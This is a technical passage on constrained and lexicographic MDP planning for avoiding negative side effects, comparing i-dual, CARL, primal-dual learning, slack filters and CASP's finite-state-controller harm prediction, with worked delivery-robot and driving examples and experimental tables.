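The full program has one variable for every state-action pair, so it soon becomes too large to solve. Miura and colleagues tried it on simulated rescue missions with about 88 million states, and it solved none of them within an hour of computing time and 2 GB of memory. But a good plan visits very few of those states. For example, a vehicle that heads straight for a known survivor doesn't need a plan for distant parts of the map.

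*Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2016) introduced i-dual, which builds the linear program outwards from the start state. For each state, it needs optimistic estimates of the task cost and of every limited cost remaining before the goal.

1. Begin with a program that contains only the starting state.
2. Expand every unexplored state that the current plan reaches, by adding its actions and the states they can lead to.
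3. Treat the remaining unexplored states as temporary goals. A plan that ends in one pays the estimated costs from there.
4. Solve this small program with all the cost limits. If the plan still reaches temporary goals, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

When the algorithm stops, the plan ends only in real goals or known dead ends, so its costs contain no estimates. Any plan that leaves the explored area costs at least as much as its optimistic estimate, and the solver has already found that no such estimate beats the final plan. The final plan is therefore optimal for the whole problem. If a small program has no solution even with optimistic estimates, neither does the full program, so the planner can report a conflict early.

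Cost estimates that are too high can speed up i-dual's search. If i-dual overestimates only the task cost, its plan still meets the limits but may not be optimal. If it overestimates a cost that has a limit, it may miss a solution that exists.

Trevizan and colleagues compared i-dual with the full program on sets of 30 random problems, allowing 30 minutes for each. These are average times with optimistic estimates. In the rescue problems, half the other locations might also hold a survivor.

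| Problem | Full program | i-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue on a 4 × 4 grid, known survivor 1 step away | 598 s | 0.1 s |
| Rescue on a 4 × 4 grid, known survivor 4 steps away | 623 s | 220 s |
| Rescue on a 5 × 5 grid, known survivor 3 steps away | none solved | 30 s |
| One elevator, 3 people waiting and 2 more expected | 10 s | 185 s |

In the second row, the full program contained about 103,000 states, and i-dual explored about 4,100 of them. The elevator problems had fewer than 40,000 reachable states, so the full program was easy to build. On these problems, i-dual lost time computing estimates and repeatedly solving partial programs.

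Miura and colleagues found the same pattern when they used i-dual for ranked objectives with slack. On one simulated racetrack with a small slack, the full program took 58 seconds and i-dual took 379. They reduced i-dual's time to 45 seconds by reusing information from the first pass, which solves for the task cost alone. That pass can also record optimistic estimates of the other costs, which guide the later passes. On the rescue missions with 88 million states, one version of this method solved 28 of 30 problems with a small slack, typically generating only a few thousand states.

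### Searching for the price

For a fixed price, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which has very fast planning methods. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) therefore introduces CARL, an algorithm that searches over prices instead of visit counts. CARL works on tasks that end at a goal, but the delivery robot example illustrates the idea.

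At a price of 0, the robot always works fast, and the upper bound on its reward falls by 1.30 per unit of price because its repairs exceed the limit by 1.30. At a price of 10, it always works carefully, and the bound rises by 1.8 per unit because its repairs are 1.8 below the limit. The two lines, 68.97 − 1.30λ and 60 + 1.8λ, cross at a price of λ = 2.89. The algorithm solves the problem again at that price, finds that the bound cannot go lower, and stops.

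The algorithm then has to recover a plan, since the price alone does not determine one. Ordinary planners stop once they have one best policy, so Schmalz and Trevizan changed the stopping rule to keep every action tied for best. The algorithm then solves a small system for the visit counts of those actions, requiring the plan to use up every limit that has a positive price. For the robot, the tied actions are "fast" and "careful", and the system again gives f = 4 and c = 4.2.

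In their tests, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem, CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 problems, and the best earlier exact methods, i-dual and a successor, solved 808. Where all the algorithms solved every problem, CARL was about ten times as fast as the strongest of the others. It tried 6.7 prices on average and never more than 30. One reason is that few limits mattered. An average of 0.62 limits per problem had a positive price, and no problem had more than two.

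With several limits, CARL adjusts one price at a time, so it can get stuck where only changing two prices together would help. CARL can detect this and switch to a slower method that always converges, but in some one-elevator problems the slower method ran out of time. In one such set of 30 problems, CARL solved 25 and i-dual solved all 30. CARL's cost estimates in the main tests also ignored the limits, which made it slow when limits were tight. In a printer-scheduling problem with a strict limit on failures, it took 601 seconds, while i-dual's successor took 65. With loose limits, CARL solved every printer problem, including several sets in which the earlier methods solved none.

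### Learning the price from experience

All these methods need the transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn by trial and error can instead estimate its reward and cost from its own runs, and adjust its policy and the price in turn:

1. Change the policy to increase V(π) − λV_c(π).
2. Change the price to max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

Primal-dual learning raises the constraint price while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. The method is popular because it needs only small changes to standard learning algorithms.

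The policy often fails to settle. Suppose the delivery robot finds the exact best policy for each price and η is 1. The price starts at 0 and climbs through 1.30 and 2.61 to 3.91 while the robot works fast. At 3.91 the robot switches to careful work, and the price drops to 2.11. The robot then switches back, the price rises to 3.41, and so on. A smaller η keeps the price closer to 2.89, but the robot still switches between a policy with 3.10 repairs and one with none.

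If the policy also changes gradually, it lags behind the price. The price keeps rising while the robot breaks down too often, so by the time the cost has fallen to the limit, the price is too high. The robot is then too cautious until the price falls again. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the process can be slow and is sensitive to the relative sizes of the policy and price steps. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that even when the method converges, it guarantees little about safety during training.

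Many engineers treat the price update as a controller, like a thermostat, and try to damp it. The basic update responds only to the accumulated excess cost. PID (proportional-integral-derivative) methods also respond to the current excess and its trend. This reduces overshooting but, as *CSPO* points out, adds settings to tune. *LOCU* (2026) tested a range of settings on a task with several cost limits and found that only a narrow range kept the costs reasonably steady near the limits.

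*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. Its method includes the basic and PID updates as special cases. It reduced oscillation in simulations but still needs testing on real robots. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which a neural network learns a separate price for each state. Such a network makes the oscillation worse, so the paper adds a penalty that responds immediately to violations.

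### From oscillation to one usable policy

The average of the oscillating policies is much better than any one of them. In the long run, the robot in the example works fast in 58% of rounds. This gives the same averages as the single coin toss before the start, so it matches the constrained optimum. Much of the theory of primal-dual learning is about this average.

One option is to store every policy and pick one at random before each run. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical because it takes a lot of memory and the cost limit holds only on average over the random choice.

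Averaging the visit counts, as Li and colleagues do, avoids both problems, and for the robot it gives the same policy as the linear program. They show that the loss compared with the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T episodes, so halving the loss takes four times as many episodes. To avoid violations during learning, the agent must start with a policy known to be strictly within the limits. However, the agent has to maintain visit counts for every state and action, which is impractical for a large neural network policy.

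Last-iterate methods instead make the final policy converge. They usually add a small bonus for randomness to the reward. Under the robot's best policy, the probability of working fast then falls smoothly as the price rises, instead of jumping at 2.89, so some price leads to exactly 1.8 repairs. The bonus slightly distorts the solution, so the algorithm has to keep it small, which slows learning. Ding and colleagues analysed this approach and an "optimistic" one, which takes a trial step and then uses the gradient there for the real step.

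In the paper's experiment, a standard primal-dual method oscillated and ended with a policy that violated the constraint. The paper's two methods both ended with policies that satisfied it. A PID method also avoided the oscillation, but its policy was far from optimal.

Lu and colleagues improved the guarantees for problems with several limits. Their method can either solve the problem accurately at each price before changing the price, or make only one policy update per price after an accurate start. The table gives the number of policy updates needed to come within ε of both the optimal reward and the limits, as a power of 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

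| Method | Updates needed | To halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, randomness bonus | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times as many |
| Lu and colleagues, one update per price | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times as many |
| Lu and colleagues, accurate solution at each price | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/ε) | only a few more |

The optimistic method looks by far the best, but its rate depends on constants that can be arbitrarily large, and its proof assumes that every state is a possible starting state. Lu and colleagues don't need that last assumption. They also show that a few policy updates per price achieve most of the possible gain, with three updates reducing the exponent to 2.375.

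A solution within ε of a limit can still exceed it slightly. Ding and colleagues remove this excess by having the algorithm aim for a slightly stricter limit. The lost reward is the change in the limit multiplied by the constraint price. For the delivery robot, aiming for 1.75 repairs instead of 1.8 reduces the reward by 0.05 × 2.89 = 0.14.

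## One slack for the whole task or a share for each state

The linear program has one slack for the whole task, and a plan may use all of it on a single action. The planner that Wray and colleagues introduced in 2015 for ranked objectives instead divides the slack among the states, which simplifies planning but can leave most of the slack unused.

### A filter on the actions in each state

Their planner solves a lexicographic MDP (LMDP) by extending value iteration, the standard method of repeatedly replacing each state's value with its highest Q(s,a) until the values stop changing. With the task ranked first and harm second, lexicographic value iteration works as follows:

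1. Run value iteration on the task reward to find V*(s) and Q*(s,a).
2. In each state, keep only the actions with V*(s) − Q*(s,a) ≤ η.
3. Run value iteration on the harm, choosing only among the actions that remain.

With more objectives, the planner repeats the last two steps for each one, so the sets of actions can only shrink. The allowance for each action is η = (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the slack in the LMDP literature, written ζ in CASP. With γ = 0.9, each action may reduce the value by up to a tenth of the slack, and with γ = 0.99, by up to a hundredth.

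To see why this keeps the total loss within δ, write ℓ(s,a) for the loss V*(s) − Q*(s,a). By the definition of Q,

V*(s) = ℓ(s,a) + r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s,a,s′) V*(s′).

Substituting the same equation for each V*(s′), and so on for every later step, splits the optimal value into the rewards that a policy collects and the losses it makes along the way. Adding them up with the policy's visit counts gives

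V* − V(π) = Σ_{s,a} ℓ(s,a) y(s,a).

The visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if no action loses more than η, the total loss is at most η/(1 − γ) = δ. Wray and colleagues reach the same bound by unrolling value iteration and summing η + γη + γ²η + …. They call it a worst-case guarantee because it assumes that the policy takes an action as far from optimal as allowed in every state, and they say users can relax it in practice.

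The slack constraint in the linear program limits the sum of all the losses, weighted by how often they occur, while the filter limits each loss separately. With a slack of zero, the two methods agree, because both require every action the agent takes to lose nothing. With any positive slack, the linear program can use allowance left over from some states to permit larger losses in others.

### When the loss falls in one place

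Under the filter, a policy uses the whole slack only if it loses exactly η at every step, forever. If the task takes H steps, the policy can use at most a fraction 1 − γ^H of the slack. For a 20-step task, this is 64% with γ = 0.95 and 18% with γ = 0.99. Avoiding harm often takes one action that loses a lot of value rather than twenty that each lose a little, and then the policy may be unable to use any of the slack.

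Srivastava and colleagues demonstrate this with two box-pushing problems, on grids of 4 × 1 and 4 × 2 cells with a rug in the way. The robot can prevent the harm by wrapping the box at a cost of 5. They set the slack to 5, γ to 0.99 and the harm limit to zero, so the LMDP planner allows each action to lose at most 0.05. If the rest of the job would cost about 5, wrapping the box first loses 4.95, about a hundred times the allowance. The loss is slightly less than 5 because the remaining costs come one step later. The LMDP planner therefore never wraps the box, even with a perfect model of the harm. The linear program counts the 4.95 only once, against the whole slack of 5, so the robot wraps the box and causes no harm.

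An allowance of 0.05 also rules out much smaller sacrifices. A single wasted move loses about 0.95 in this corridor, so the robot can't take even one extra step to avoid the rug. It can only choose between routes that are almost equally good for the task, which means it can use little of a slack of 5. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein still reduced side effects in three test domains with an LMDP and slack, and grids often have many shortest routes, some of which may avoid the rug.

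Raising the allowance to 4.95 would permit wrapping, but the allowance would apply in every state and at every step, so the robot could also waste a move in every state. Wandering forever without touching the box causes no harm, so it would tie with wrapping and delivering the box, and nothing in the filter would make the robot prefer to finish.

The delivery robot gives a similar result for a partly different reason. With γ = 0.9 and a slack of 5, each action may lose at most 0.5. Working carefully in Ready has Q = 6 + 0.9 × 68.97 = 68.07, which is 0.90 below V*, so the filter removes it and the robot always works fast.

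| Slack | Repair cost with the filter | Repair cost with the linear program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 3.10 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

Under the filter, nothing changes until the slack reaches 8.97. Careful work then becomes acceptable, and the robot switches to it completely because it causes no breakdowns.

Part of the gap comes from the filter's all-or-nothing choice. With a slack of 5, if the robot could randomise in Ready while keeping its average loss there within 0.5, it could work carefully with probability 0.5/0.90 = 0.56, cutting the repair cost from 3.10 to 1.66. The rest of the gap comes from dividing the slack between states. In Repair the robot has only one action, which loses nothing, so the 0.83 of slack set aside for its steps there is unused. The linear program uses it in Ready instead, which raises the probability of careful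 work to 0.65 and lowers the repair cost to 1.37. In the corridor, randomising would hardly help, because an average loss of 0.05 lets the robot wrap the box with a probability of only about 1% in each state.

### A sequence of constrained problems

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (2015) that the filter can give policies arbitrarily worse than the best one, according to Miura and colleagues. The corridor example makes this plausible, because the filtered robot dirties the rug however valuable it is, while a plan within the same total slack does no damage.

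Two of the three researchers had written the LMDP paper, and their replacement keeps the ranking and the slack but solves a CMDP for each objective. Stated for costs, with slacks δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the procedure is:

1. Minimise the first cost with no limits, and call the result V₁*.
2. Minimise the second cost while keeping the first at or below V₁* + δ₁, and call the result V₂*.
3. Minimise the third cost while keeping the first at or below V₁* + δ₁ and the second at or below V₂* + δ₂.
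4. Continue down the ranking. The plan for the last objective is the answer.

If the planner solves each problem exactly, for example with the linear program over visit counts, the final plan is optimal for the ranked problem.

Each limit after the first depends on the slacks above it, so adding slack to one objective can worsen the result for a lower one. Suppose a robot ranks time first, stains second and noise third. One route takes 10 minutes, leaves a stain and is silent. Another takes 12 minutes, leaves no stain and is noisy. With no slack on time, the robot takes the silent route. If the owner allows 2 extra minutes but no slack on stains, the second pass finds a plan with no stains and sets the stain limit to zero, so the robot has to take the noisy route. Miura and colleagues point out that such reversals can occur even when every step is exact, so anyone who adjusts a slack should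 check all the objectives below it.

### Racetracks, rescues and hybrid engines

Miura and colleagues compared the exact method with the filter on three kinds of problem. In the racetrack problems, a car can change its speed in each direction by at most 1 per step, and the planner prioritizes time to the finish, then changes of velocity, then entering unsafe places. In the rescue problems, a vehicle has to find a survivor and bring her to safety, with time ranked above fuel. In the hybrid-car problems, the planner chooses a route and decides at each intersection whether to run the petrol engine. It prioritizes travel time, then energy, then the number of times the engine switches on or off.

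These tasks have no discounting, so the formula (1 − γ)δ would give an allowance of zero. The researchers instead set the allowance for each action to the same number as the slack for the whole task. As a result, the filter is much more permissive than the exact method and loses its guarantee on the total.

On a rescue problem, the filtered plans still jumped from one combination of time and fuel to another as the allowance grew, while the exact plans changed gradually. On an open racetrack, the filtered plans gave up no time for the other two objectives, though the two methods' values for those objectives were not very different. On the other two tracks and a hybrid-car problem, both methods reached similar values, but the filter's fluctuated more. The gap in quality was modest in several of these tests, but they provide little evidence about the safe allowance of (1 − γ)δ, which is far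 stricter and failed completely in the corridor.

The exact method also has to be fast enough, so the table compares three ways of solving the sequence of CMDPs: the full linear program, i-dual, and i-dual with a first pass by LAO*, a search method for single-objective problems. All the slacks are 1.

| Problem | States | Full program | i-dual | LAO*, then i-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open racetrack | 74,636 | 813 s | 30 s | 26 s |
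| Symmetrical racetrack | 61,862 | 142 s | 193 s | 48 s |
| Third racetrack | 14,270 | 85 s | 187 s | 81 s |
| Hybrid car, Amherst to Northampton | 34,777 | 195 s | 83 s | 68 s |
| Hybrid car, Northampton to Holyoke | 34,945 | 84 s | 49 s | 41 s |

On the third racetrack, the search had to generate more than half of all the states, so it saved almost nothing. With a slack of 5 on the same track, it generated fewer states and its time fell to 18 seconds, compared with 159 seconds for the full program.

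The rescue problems were too large for the full program. The search methods solved 20 or 21 of 30 instances on a 5 × 5 grid with a known survivor four steps away, possible survivors in three quarters of the other locations, and a slack of 1. They generated around 10,000 states on average in the instances that every method solved.

### What the filter does well

The filter always produces a deterministic policy. Finding the best deterministic policy within a slack for the whole task is NP-hard, so the filter is a quick compromise for a planner that must not randomise.

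Wray and colleagues' bound also holds in every state, so a robot that is picked up and put down elsewhere still loses at most δ from there. The linear program limits only the average loss over the starting distribution. In their method, the permitted actions in a state do not depend on how the agent got there, so re-planning halfway with the same allowance gives the same filter. A CMDP planner has to carry over what remains of its limit.

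Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, make a similar argument for strict rankings, without slack. They show that optimal policies under such a ranking keep many desirable properties of ordinary MDPs that CMDP policies lose. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer, but goes for it from a state where both directions are equally safe. The filter is exact for these problems because there is no slack to divide.

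The ranking can also differ between regions of the state space, which the sequence of CMDPs above does not allow for. In Wray and colleagues' driving experiments, a state records the last two intersections, whether the driver is tired and whether the car is driving itself. The driver may become tired at each transition, with a probability of 0.1, and the ranking then switches. The slack on travel time is 10 seconds. On a map of central Boston, the resulting plan sent an attentive driver along the more direct route and a tired one along a longer route on which the car could drive itself. When the ranking differs between regions, the proof that the values converge also assumes that the region with the largest error converges first and then stays fixed. This can happen, for example, when one region contains the goal and the values in the others depend on it.

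Wray and colleagues preferred the filter partly because it needs less computation. In tests on ten city maps, it took up to about four times as long as ordinary value iteration on a weighted sum, and usually much less. For New York, with 3,608 states, the filter took 16,219 seconds and value iteration took 14,522, and a graphics processor cut the filter's time to 526 seconds. But Miura and colleagues' full linear program solved a hybrid-car problem with almost ten times as many states in 195 seconds. The problems and computers differ, so the comparison is rough, but computing time no longer looks like a strong reason to avoid the exact method for problems with a few tens of thousands of states.

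The filter has a clearer advantage when the agent learns by trial and error. Q-learning, a standard method, already estimates Q(s,a) for each action, so the agent can compare the estimates and discard actions without knowing the transition probabilities. But when the allowance is small, estimation errors can remove good actions. If each action may lose 0.05, an error of 0.1 in one estimate can remove an action that loses nothing. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* examines problems with existing methods for ranked objectives and proposes both practical fixes and an alternative that optimises the policy directly.

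Planners still use the filter for new kinds of objective. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies it when the top-ranked objective is the highest single cost in a run rather than the total, so the state must include the highest cost so far. The paper allows a small tolerance ε at each step. Without discounting, these tolerances can add up to hε over h steps, so a designer who wants a total slack of δ would need ε = δ/h.

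### Several agents and branching priorities

Some side effects come from several agents acting together. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (2024), Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues considered robots that each push a box in their own area and make loud noise only when neighbours push at the same time. Each robot learns its own task and filters its own actions with η = (1 − γ)δ. Neighbouring robots then share their remaining actions and choose the combination with the lowest expected penalty for the group. The filter suits this setting because each robot can compute its own list of acceptable actions without revealing its model of the task.

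With six robots, the method removed about 60% of the side effects, and the tasks kept at least 90% of their original value. Choudhury and colleagues attribute the low use of slack in this box-pushing test to the cautious shares for each state. In a second test, robots painting walls near narrow corridors gave up less than 5% of the task value even when the slack allowed more than 40%. In another box-pushing comparison, teams of four, five and six robots used between 3% and 7% of their slack on average. A team of seven on larger grids used 36% and removed 90% of the side effects. Longer tasks let small losses add up, which may explain part of the difference, though the teams also differed in size.

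A single ranking is also restrictive when several objectives matter for different reasons. *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019) instead orders objectives in a graph without loops. An arrow from one objective to another means that the first may lose value, up to the slack, to improve the second. A chain of arrows is an LMDP, and a graph in which several objectives all point to the same one is a CMDP. For example, a limit of 1.8 on the delivery robot's repairs is an arrow from repairs to earnings with a slack of 1.8, since the lowest possible repair cost is zero. Graphs can also combine the two patterns, so a customer could rank monitoring a room above reaching a destination and set a separate slack for each pair of objectives.

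In *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*, Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues (2022) extend these graphs to neural network policies, which they tested in simulation and on a real robot. They consider exact solutions impractical at this scale, so they use the filter in the form of a penalty. An action that loses no more than its allowance has a penalty of zero, so its reward is unchanged. Beyond the allowance, the penalty grows with the excess, and they derive how large its weight must be to keep the best action within the allowance. To guarantee a total slack of δ, they again set η = (1 − γ)δ, so a single precaution that loses more than η, such as wrapping the box, would still be ruled out.

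## Learning to predict harm from labelled trajectories

The linear program and the filter both need a cost for each kind of harm. If designers overlooked a kind of harm, they cannot specify its cost, so the planner has to learn it from feedback on the agent's behaviour. An ordinary regression can estimate the cost of Markovian harm, but non-Markovian harm needs a predictor with memory.

### A penalty for each action

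In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) collect feedback, train a model to predict the penalty for every state and action, and plan again with the predicted penalties. The model in their 2022 paper is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

The forest uses only a few features, which in the driving tests are the car's speed, whether there is a puddle, and whether pedestrians are nearby. These features have at most eight combinations, so feedback about one puddle on the 15 by 15 grid also applies to all the others. The true penalty is 10 for splashing pedestrians and 5 for any other splash.

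Saisubramanian and colleagues compare five sources of feedback:

- **Random queries:** the agent picks states and actions at random, and a person gives the exact penalty for each.
- **Approval:** a person approves or rejects randomly chosen actions. A strict person rejects all harmful actions, and a lenient one rejects only severely harmful ones.
- **Corrections:** a person watches the agent follow its original policy, stops it before an unacceptable action and names a better one.
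- **Demonstrations:** a person performs the whole task, and the agent treats every difference from its own policy as a sign of harm.
- **Exploration:** the agent tries random actions, preferably in a simulator, and receives the penalties directly.

Approval, corrections and demonstrations don't include numerical penalties, so the agent records 0 for an acceptable action and the highest penalty in the problem, here 10, for an unacceptable one.

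| Feedback | Mild harm (true penalty 5) | Severe harm (10) | No harm (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries, exploration | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Strict approval | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lenient approval | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Corrections, demonstrations | usually 10 | usually 10 | 0 or 10 |

### How feedback distorts the penalty

Strict approval works well if the agent can avoid harm altogether, because a harmless route still has a penalty of zero. Suppose instead that rugs cover the whole floor. One route crosses three cells of cheap rug, with a true penalty of 15, and another crosses two cells of expensive rug, with a true penalty of 20. After strict approval the agent's estimates are 30 and 20, so it dirties the expensive rug. Strict approval also performed worse in the box-pushing tests where harm was unavoidable. With lenient approval, the agent never learns about mild harm, however many questions it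 asks.

Corrections can make harmless actions look harmful. Suppose the agent is a car with four directions and two speeds, which gives it eight possible moves. If it is about to drive fast through a puddle and the person tells it to go straight on slowly, it records the other seven moves as harmful, including three slow ones that would splash nobody. The agent can also record a harmful move as harmless, because when every move causes harm, the person names the least harmful one.

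Demonstrations have a similar problem, since two equally clean routes can differ at every step. They also provide no information about places the demonstrator didn't visit, and the demonstrated route may be too slow for the agent's slack. In the tests with avoidable harm, more demonstrations did not always reduce the penalty, although demonstrations were still better than no feedback. 500 random queries or strict approvals were enough to reduce the penalty greatly. Corrections also needed few samples, but they require somebody to watch the agent constantly.

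In the driving tests, the source of feedback also affected how much of the grid 7,000 queries covered. Random queries and approvals covered the most. Exploration covered the least because the agent mostly stayed near its original route, whether it chose random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. Exploration still reduced harm effectively, probably because the states near that route are the ones the task requires.

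*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) later tested combinations of feedback types. Corrections again needed the fewest queries, while approvals needed many more, even when the person also stated how severe the harm was. Adding corrections to approvals helped considerably. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task but after them in a task with breakable vases, so the method chooses both the states to ask about and the type of feedback as it learns. In a navigation task where some harm was unavoidable, it raised the average task cost from 36.1 to 49.2, close to the 51.4 of an agent that knew every penalty. The feedback in these tests was simulated, and the method assumes that people answer immediately and correctly.

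### Labels for whole trajectories

All these methods assume that the features explain the harm. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the box-pushing features, the agent received conflicting feedback about situations that looked the same to it, and it avoided less harm.

A missing history causes the same conflict, which is why Srivastava and colleagues label whole trajectories. If several kinds of harm occur in one trajectory, the most severe normally determines the label. In the box-pushing task, harm is mild if the robot has dirtied between 1% and 25% of the rug by the end, and severe if it has dirtied more. In the driving task, driving fast through a puddle near pedestrians even once counts as severe harm. People sort finished trajectories into categories, which is easier than assigning a number to each action.

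### The finite state controller

A finite state controller (FSC) reads a trajectory one step at a time. Its only memory is which of a small number of nodes it is in. Srivastava and colleagues define it by these parts:

- Σ, a set of true-or-false features, such as "high speed".
- U, a finite set of nodes, including a start node u_s and a terminal node u_⊥.
- E, a set of outputs, with one for each category of harm and a blank output ρ.
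- δ(u′|u,σ), the probability of moving from node u to node u′ after observation σ.
- ω(c|u,σ,u′), the probability of output c on that move.

An observation σ lists which features are true at one step. The designer supplies a labelling function L(s,a,s′) that computes σ from the old state, the action and the new state. The learning algorithm estimates δ and ω.

For harm that depends on the history, the controller outputs a blank at every step until the trajectory ends. It then enters u_⊥, outputs one category and stays there. For Markovian harm, it can output a category at every step.

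### One car trip, step by step

The driving task has four features: a puddle with pedestrians nearby, a puddle without pedestrians, high speed, and goal reached. To keep the example small, we count three or more fast drives through puddles ("splashes") as mild harm, and any fast drive through a puddle near pedestrians as severe harm. Besides the start and terminal nodes, the controller needs nodes for 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more" splashes, and one for "pedestrian splashed".

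| Step | What the car does | True features | Next node | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives fast on a dry road | high speed | 0 | blank |
| 2 | Drives fast through a puddle | puddle without pedestrians, high speed | 1 | blank |
| 3 | Drives slowly through a puddle | puddle without pedestrians | 1 | blank |
| 4 | Drives fast through a puddle | puddle without pedestrians, high speed | 2 | blank |
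| 5 | Drives fast through a puddle | puddle without pedestrians, high speed | 3 or more | blank |
| 6 | Reaches the goal slowly on a dry road | goal reached | terminal | mild |

If pedestrians had been nearby at step 4, the controller would have moved to "pedestrian splashed", stayed there until the end and output "severe". The output depends on the last observation as well as the last node, so a third splash on the final step would still count. The features don't include the car's position, so two trips through different streets produce the same output if their sequences of observations are the same.

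The moves in a learned controller are usually uncertain. If each splash increases the count with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, three splashes bring the count to "3 or more" with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The controller then predicts mild harm with probability 0.73 and no harm with probability 0.27.

The rule in the experiments is harder, because mild harm requires driving fast through puddles on more than a quarter of the route's steps. One way to check this is to add 3 points for each such step and subtract 1 for every other step. A positive total means mild harm. On a 28-step route, the shortest from corner to corner of the grid, the total could range from −28 to 84. A controller with seven nodes cannot track this total exactly, so it can only approximate the rule.

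### Fitting a controller with hidden nodes

The training data contain the observations and the final label of each trajectory, but not the nodes. If the nodes were known, fitting the controller would only require counting. For example, if the controller observed a splash at node 1 ten times and moved to node 2 on nine of those occasions, the estimate of δ for that move would be 0.9.

Expectation-maximisation replaces the unknown counts with expected ones. It starts from random values of δ and ω and repeats two steps:

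1. Use the current δ and ω to compute how likely each sequence of nodes is, given the observations and the label, and how often each move is expected to occur.
2. Divide the expected counts by their totals to get new values of δ and ω.

Suppose a controller starts in node A and can move to node B, but never back. A splash moves it from A to B with probability 0.6. A trip gets the label "mild" with probability 0.2 if it ends in A and 0.7 if it ends in B. The first training trip has two splashes and the label "mild".

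| Nodes | Probability of the nodes | Probability of nodes and label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0.16 | 0.032 | 5% |
| A, A, B | 0.24 | 0.168 | 27% |
| A, B, B | 0.60 | 0.420 | 68% |

On this trip, the expected number of times the controller stays in A after a splash is 2 × 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.37, and the expected number of moves to B is 0.95. For a second trip, with one splash and the label "none", the same calculation gives 0.64 stays and 0.36 moves. The totals are 1.01 stays and 1.31 moves, so the new probability of moving to B is 1.31/2.32 = 0.56. The probability of "mild" falls from 0.2 to 0.07 for trips that end in A and rises from 0.7 to 0.72 for trips that end in B.

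With the new values, the probability of getting both labels right rises from 0.31 to 0.34. Expectation-maximisation never lowers this probability, but here no values can raise it above 0.385, because two nodes are too few to distinguish reliably between one splash and two. With a third node for the second splash, the probability could reach 1.

Listing every sequence of nodes is impossible for longer trips. Seven nodes and 28 steps allow about 5 × 10²³ sequences. The forward-backward algorithm gets the same expected counts from two passes over the trajectory:

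forward: μ_n(t+1) = Σ_m μ_m(t) δ(n|m,σ_{t+1})
backward: β_m(t) = Σ_n δ(n|m,σ_{t+1}) β_n(t+1).

Here μ_m(t) is the probability that the observations up to step t lead to node m. β_m(t) is the probability that, from node m, the remaining observations lead to the terminal node and the correct label. The backward pass starts just before the last step T, with β_m(T−1) = δ(u_⊥|m,σ_T) ω(c|m,σ_T), where c is the label. The probability of a move from m to n at step t+1 is then proportional to

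μ_m(t) δ(n|m,σ_{t+1}) β_n(t+1).

Adding these probabilities over all steps with the same observation in all trajectories gives the expected counts for δ. The counts for ω come from the last step of each trajectory.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (Srivastava, 2023), the thesis behind CASP, shows that the computation per round grows in proportion to the number of trajectories, their length and the square of the number of nodes. With 300 trajectories of 28 steps and seven nodes, each round takes roughly 410,000 basic operations. The procedure can settle on a poor solution, so Srivastava ran it from ten random starts and kept the best controller.

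### How accurately CASP predicts harm

Srivastava and colleagues trained the controllers on 75 trajectories for box-pushing and 300 for driving, where trips are longer and the harm rule is more complex. They tested the controllers on another 305 trajectories for box-pushing and 1,155 for driving. The F1 score for a category is high only if the controller finds most of the trajectories in that category and most of its predictions of the category are correct.

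| Nodes | Box-pushing accuracy | F1: none, mild, severe | Driving accuracy | F1: none, mild, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 0.65, 0.48, 0.45 | 67.0% | 0.51, 0.51, 0.67 |
| 5 | 68.0% | 0.67, 0.49, 0.52 | 66.7% | 0.47, 0.48, 0.65 |
| 6 | 69.0% | 0.68, 0.52, 0.54 | 74.3% | 0.52, 0.67, 0.70 |
| 7 | 86.0% | 0.80, 0.75, 0.76 | 89.3% | 0.85, 0.85, 0.87 |
| 8 | 91.4% | 0.86, 0.84, 0.83 | 92.8% | 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 |
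| 9 | 91.3% | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 | 91.7% | 0.87, 0.86, 0.88 |

The biggest improvement in both tasks comes with the seventh node. Larger controllers take longer to train, so the researchers chose the smallest ones with about 90% accuracy and similar scores for all categories: eight nodes for box-pushing and seven for driving. In driving, accuracy falls slightly at nine nodes, which Srivastava attributes to overfitting.

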